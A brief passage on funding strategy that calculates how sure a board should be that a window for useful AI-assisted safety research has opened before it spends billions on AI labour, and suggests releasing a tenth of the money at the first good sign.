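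Even with a fast process, a board may hesitate because it could spend billions on a false alarm. Some of that money's value would remain, since AI labour bought too early still does some safety research. Suppose a dollar spent on a false alarm achieves a third as much as one spent in the window, and a funder who holds back during a false alarm is certain to spend the money in the real window later. The funder should spend now if the chance that the window is open is above 40%. If the funder has only a 50% chance of spending in the real window later, the threshold falls to 14%.

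A funder that trusts its own judgement can wait for better evidence, but one that expects to hesitate should act sooner. A board could also agree in advance to release a tenth of the money at the first good sign, to see whether the agents produce anything useful.
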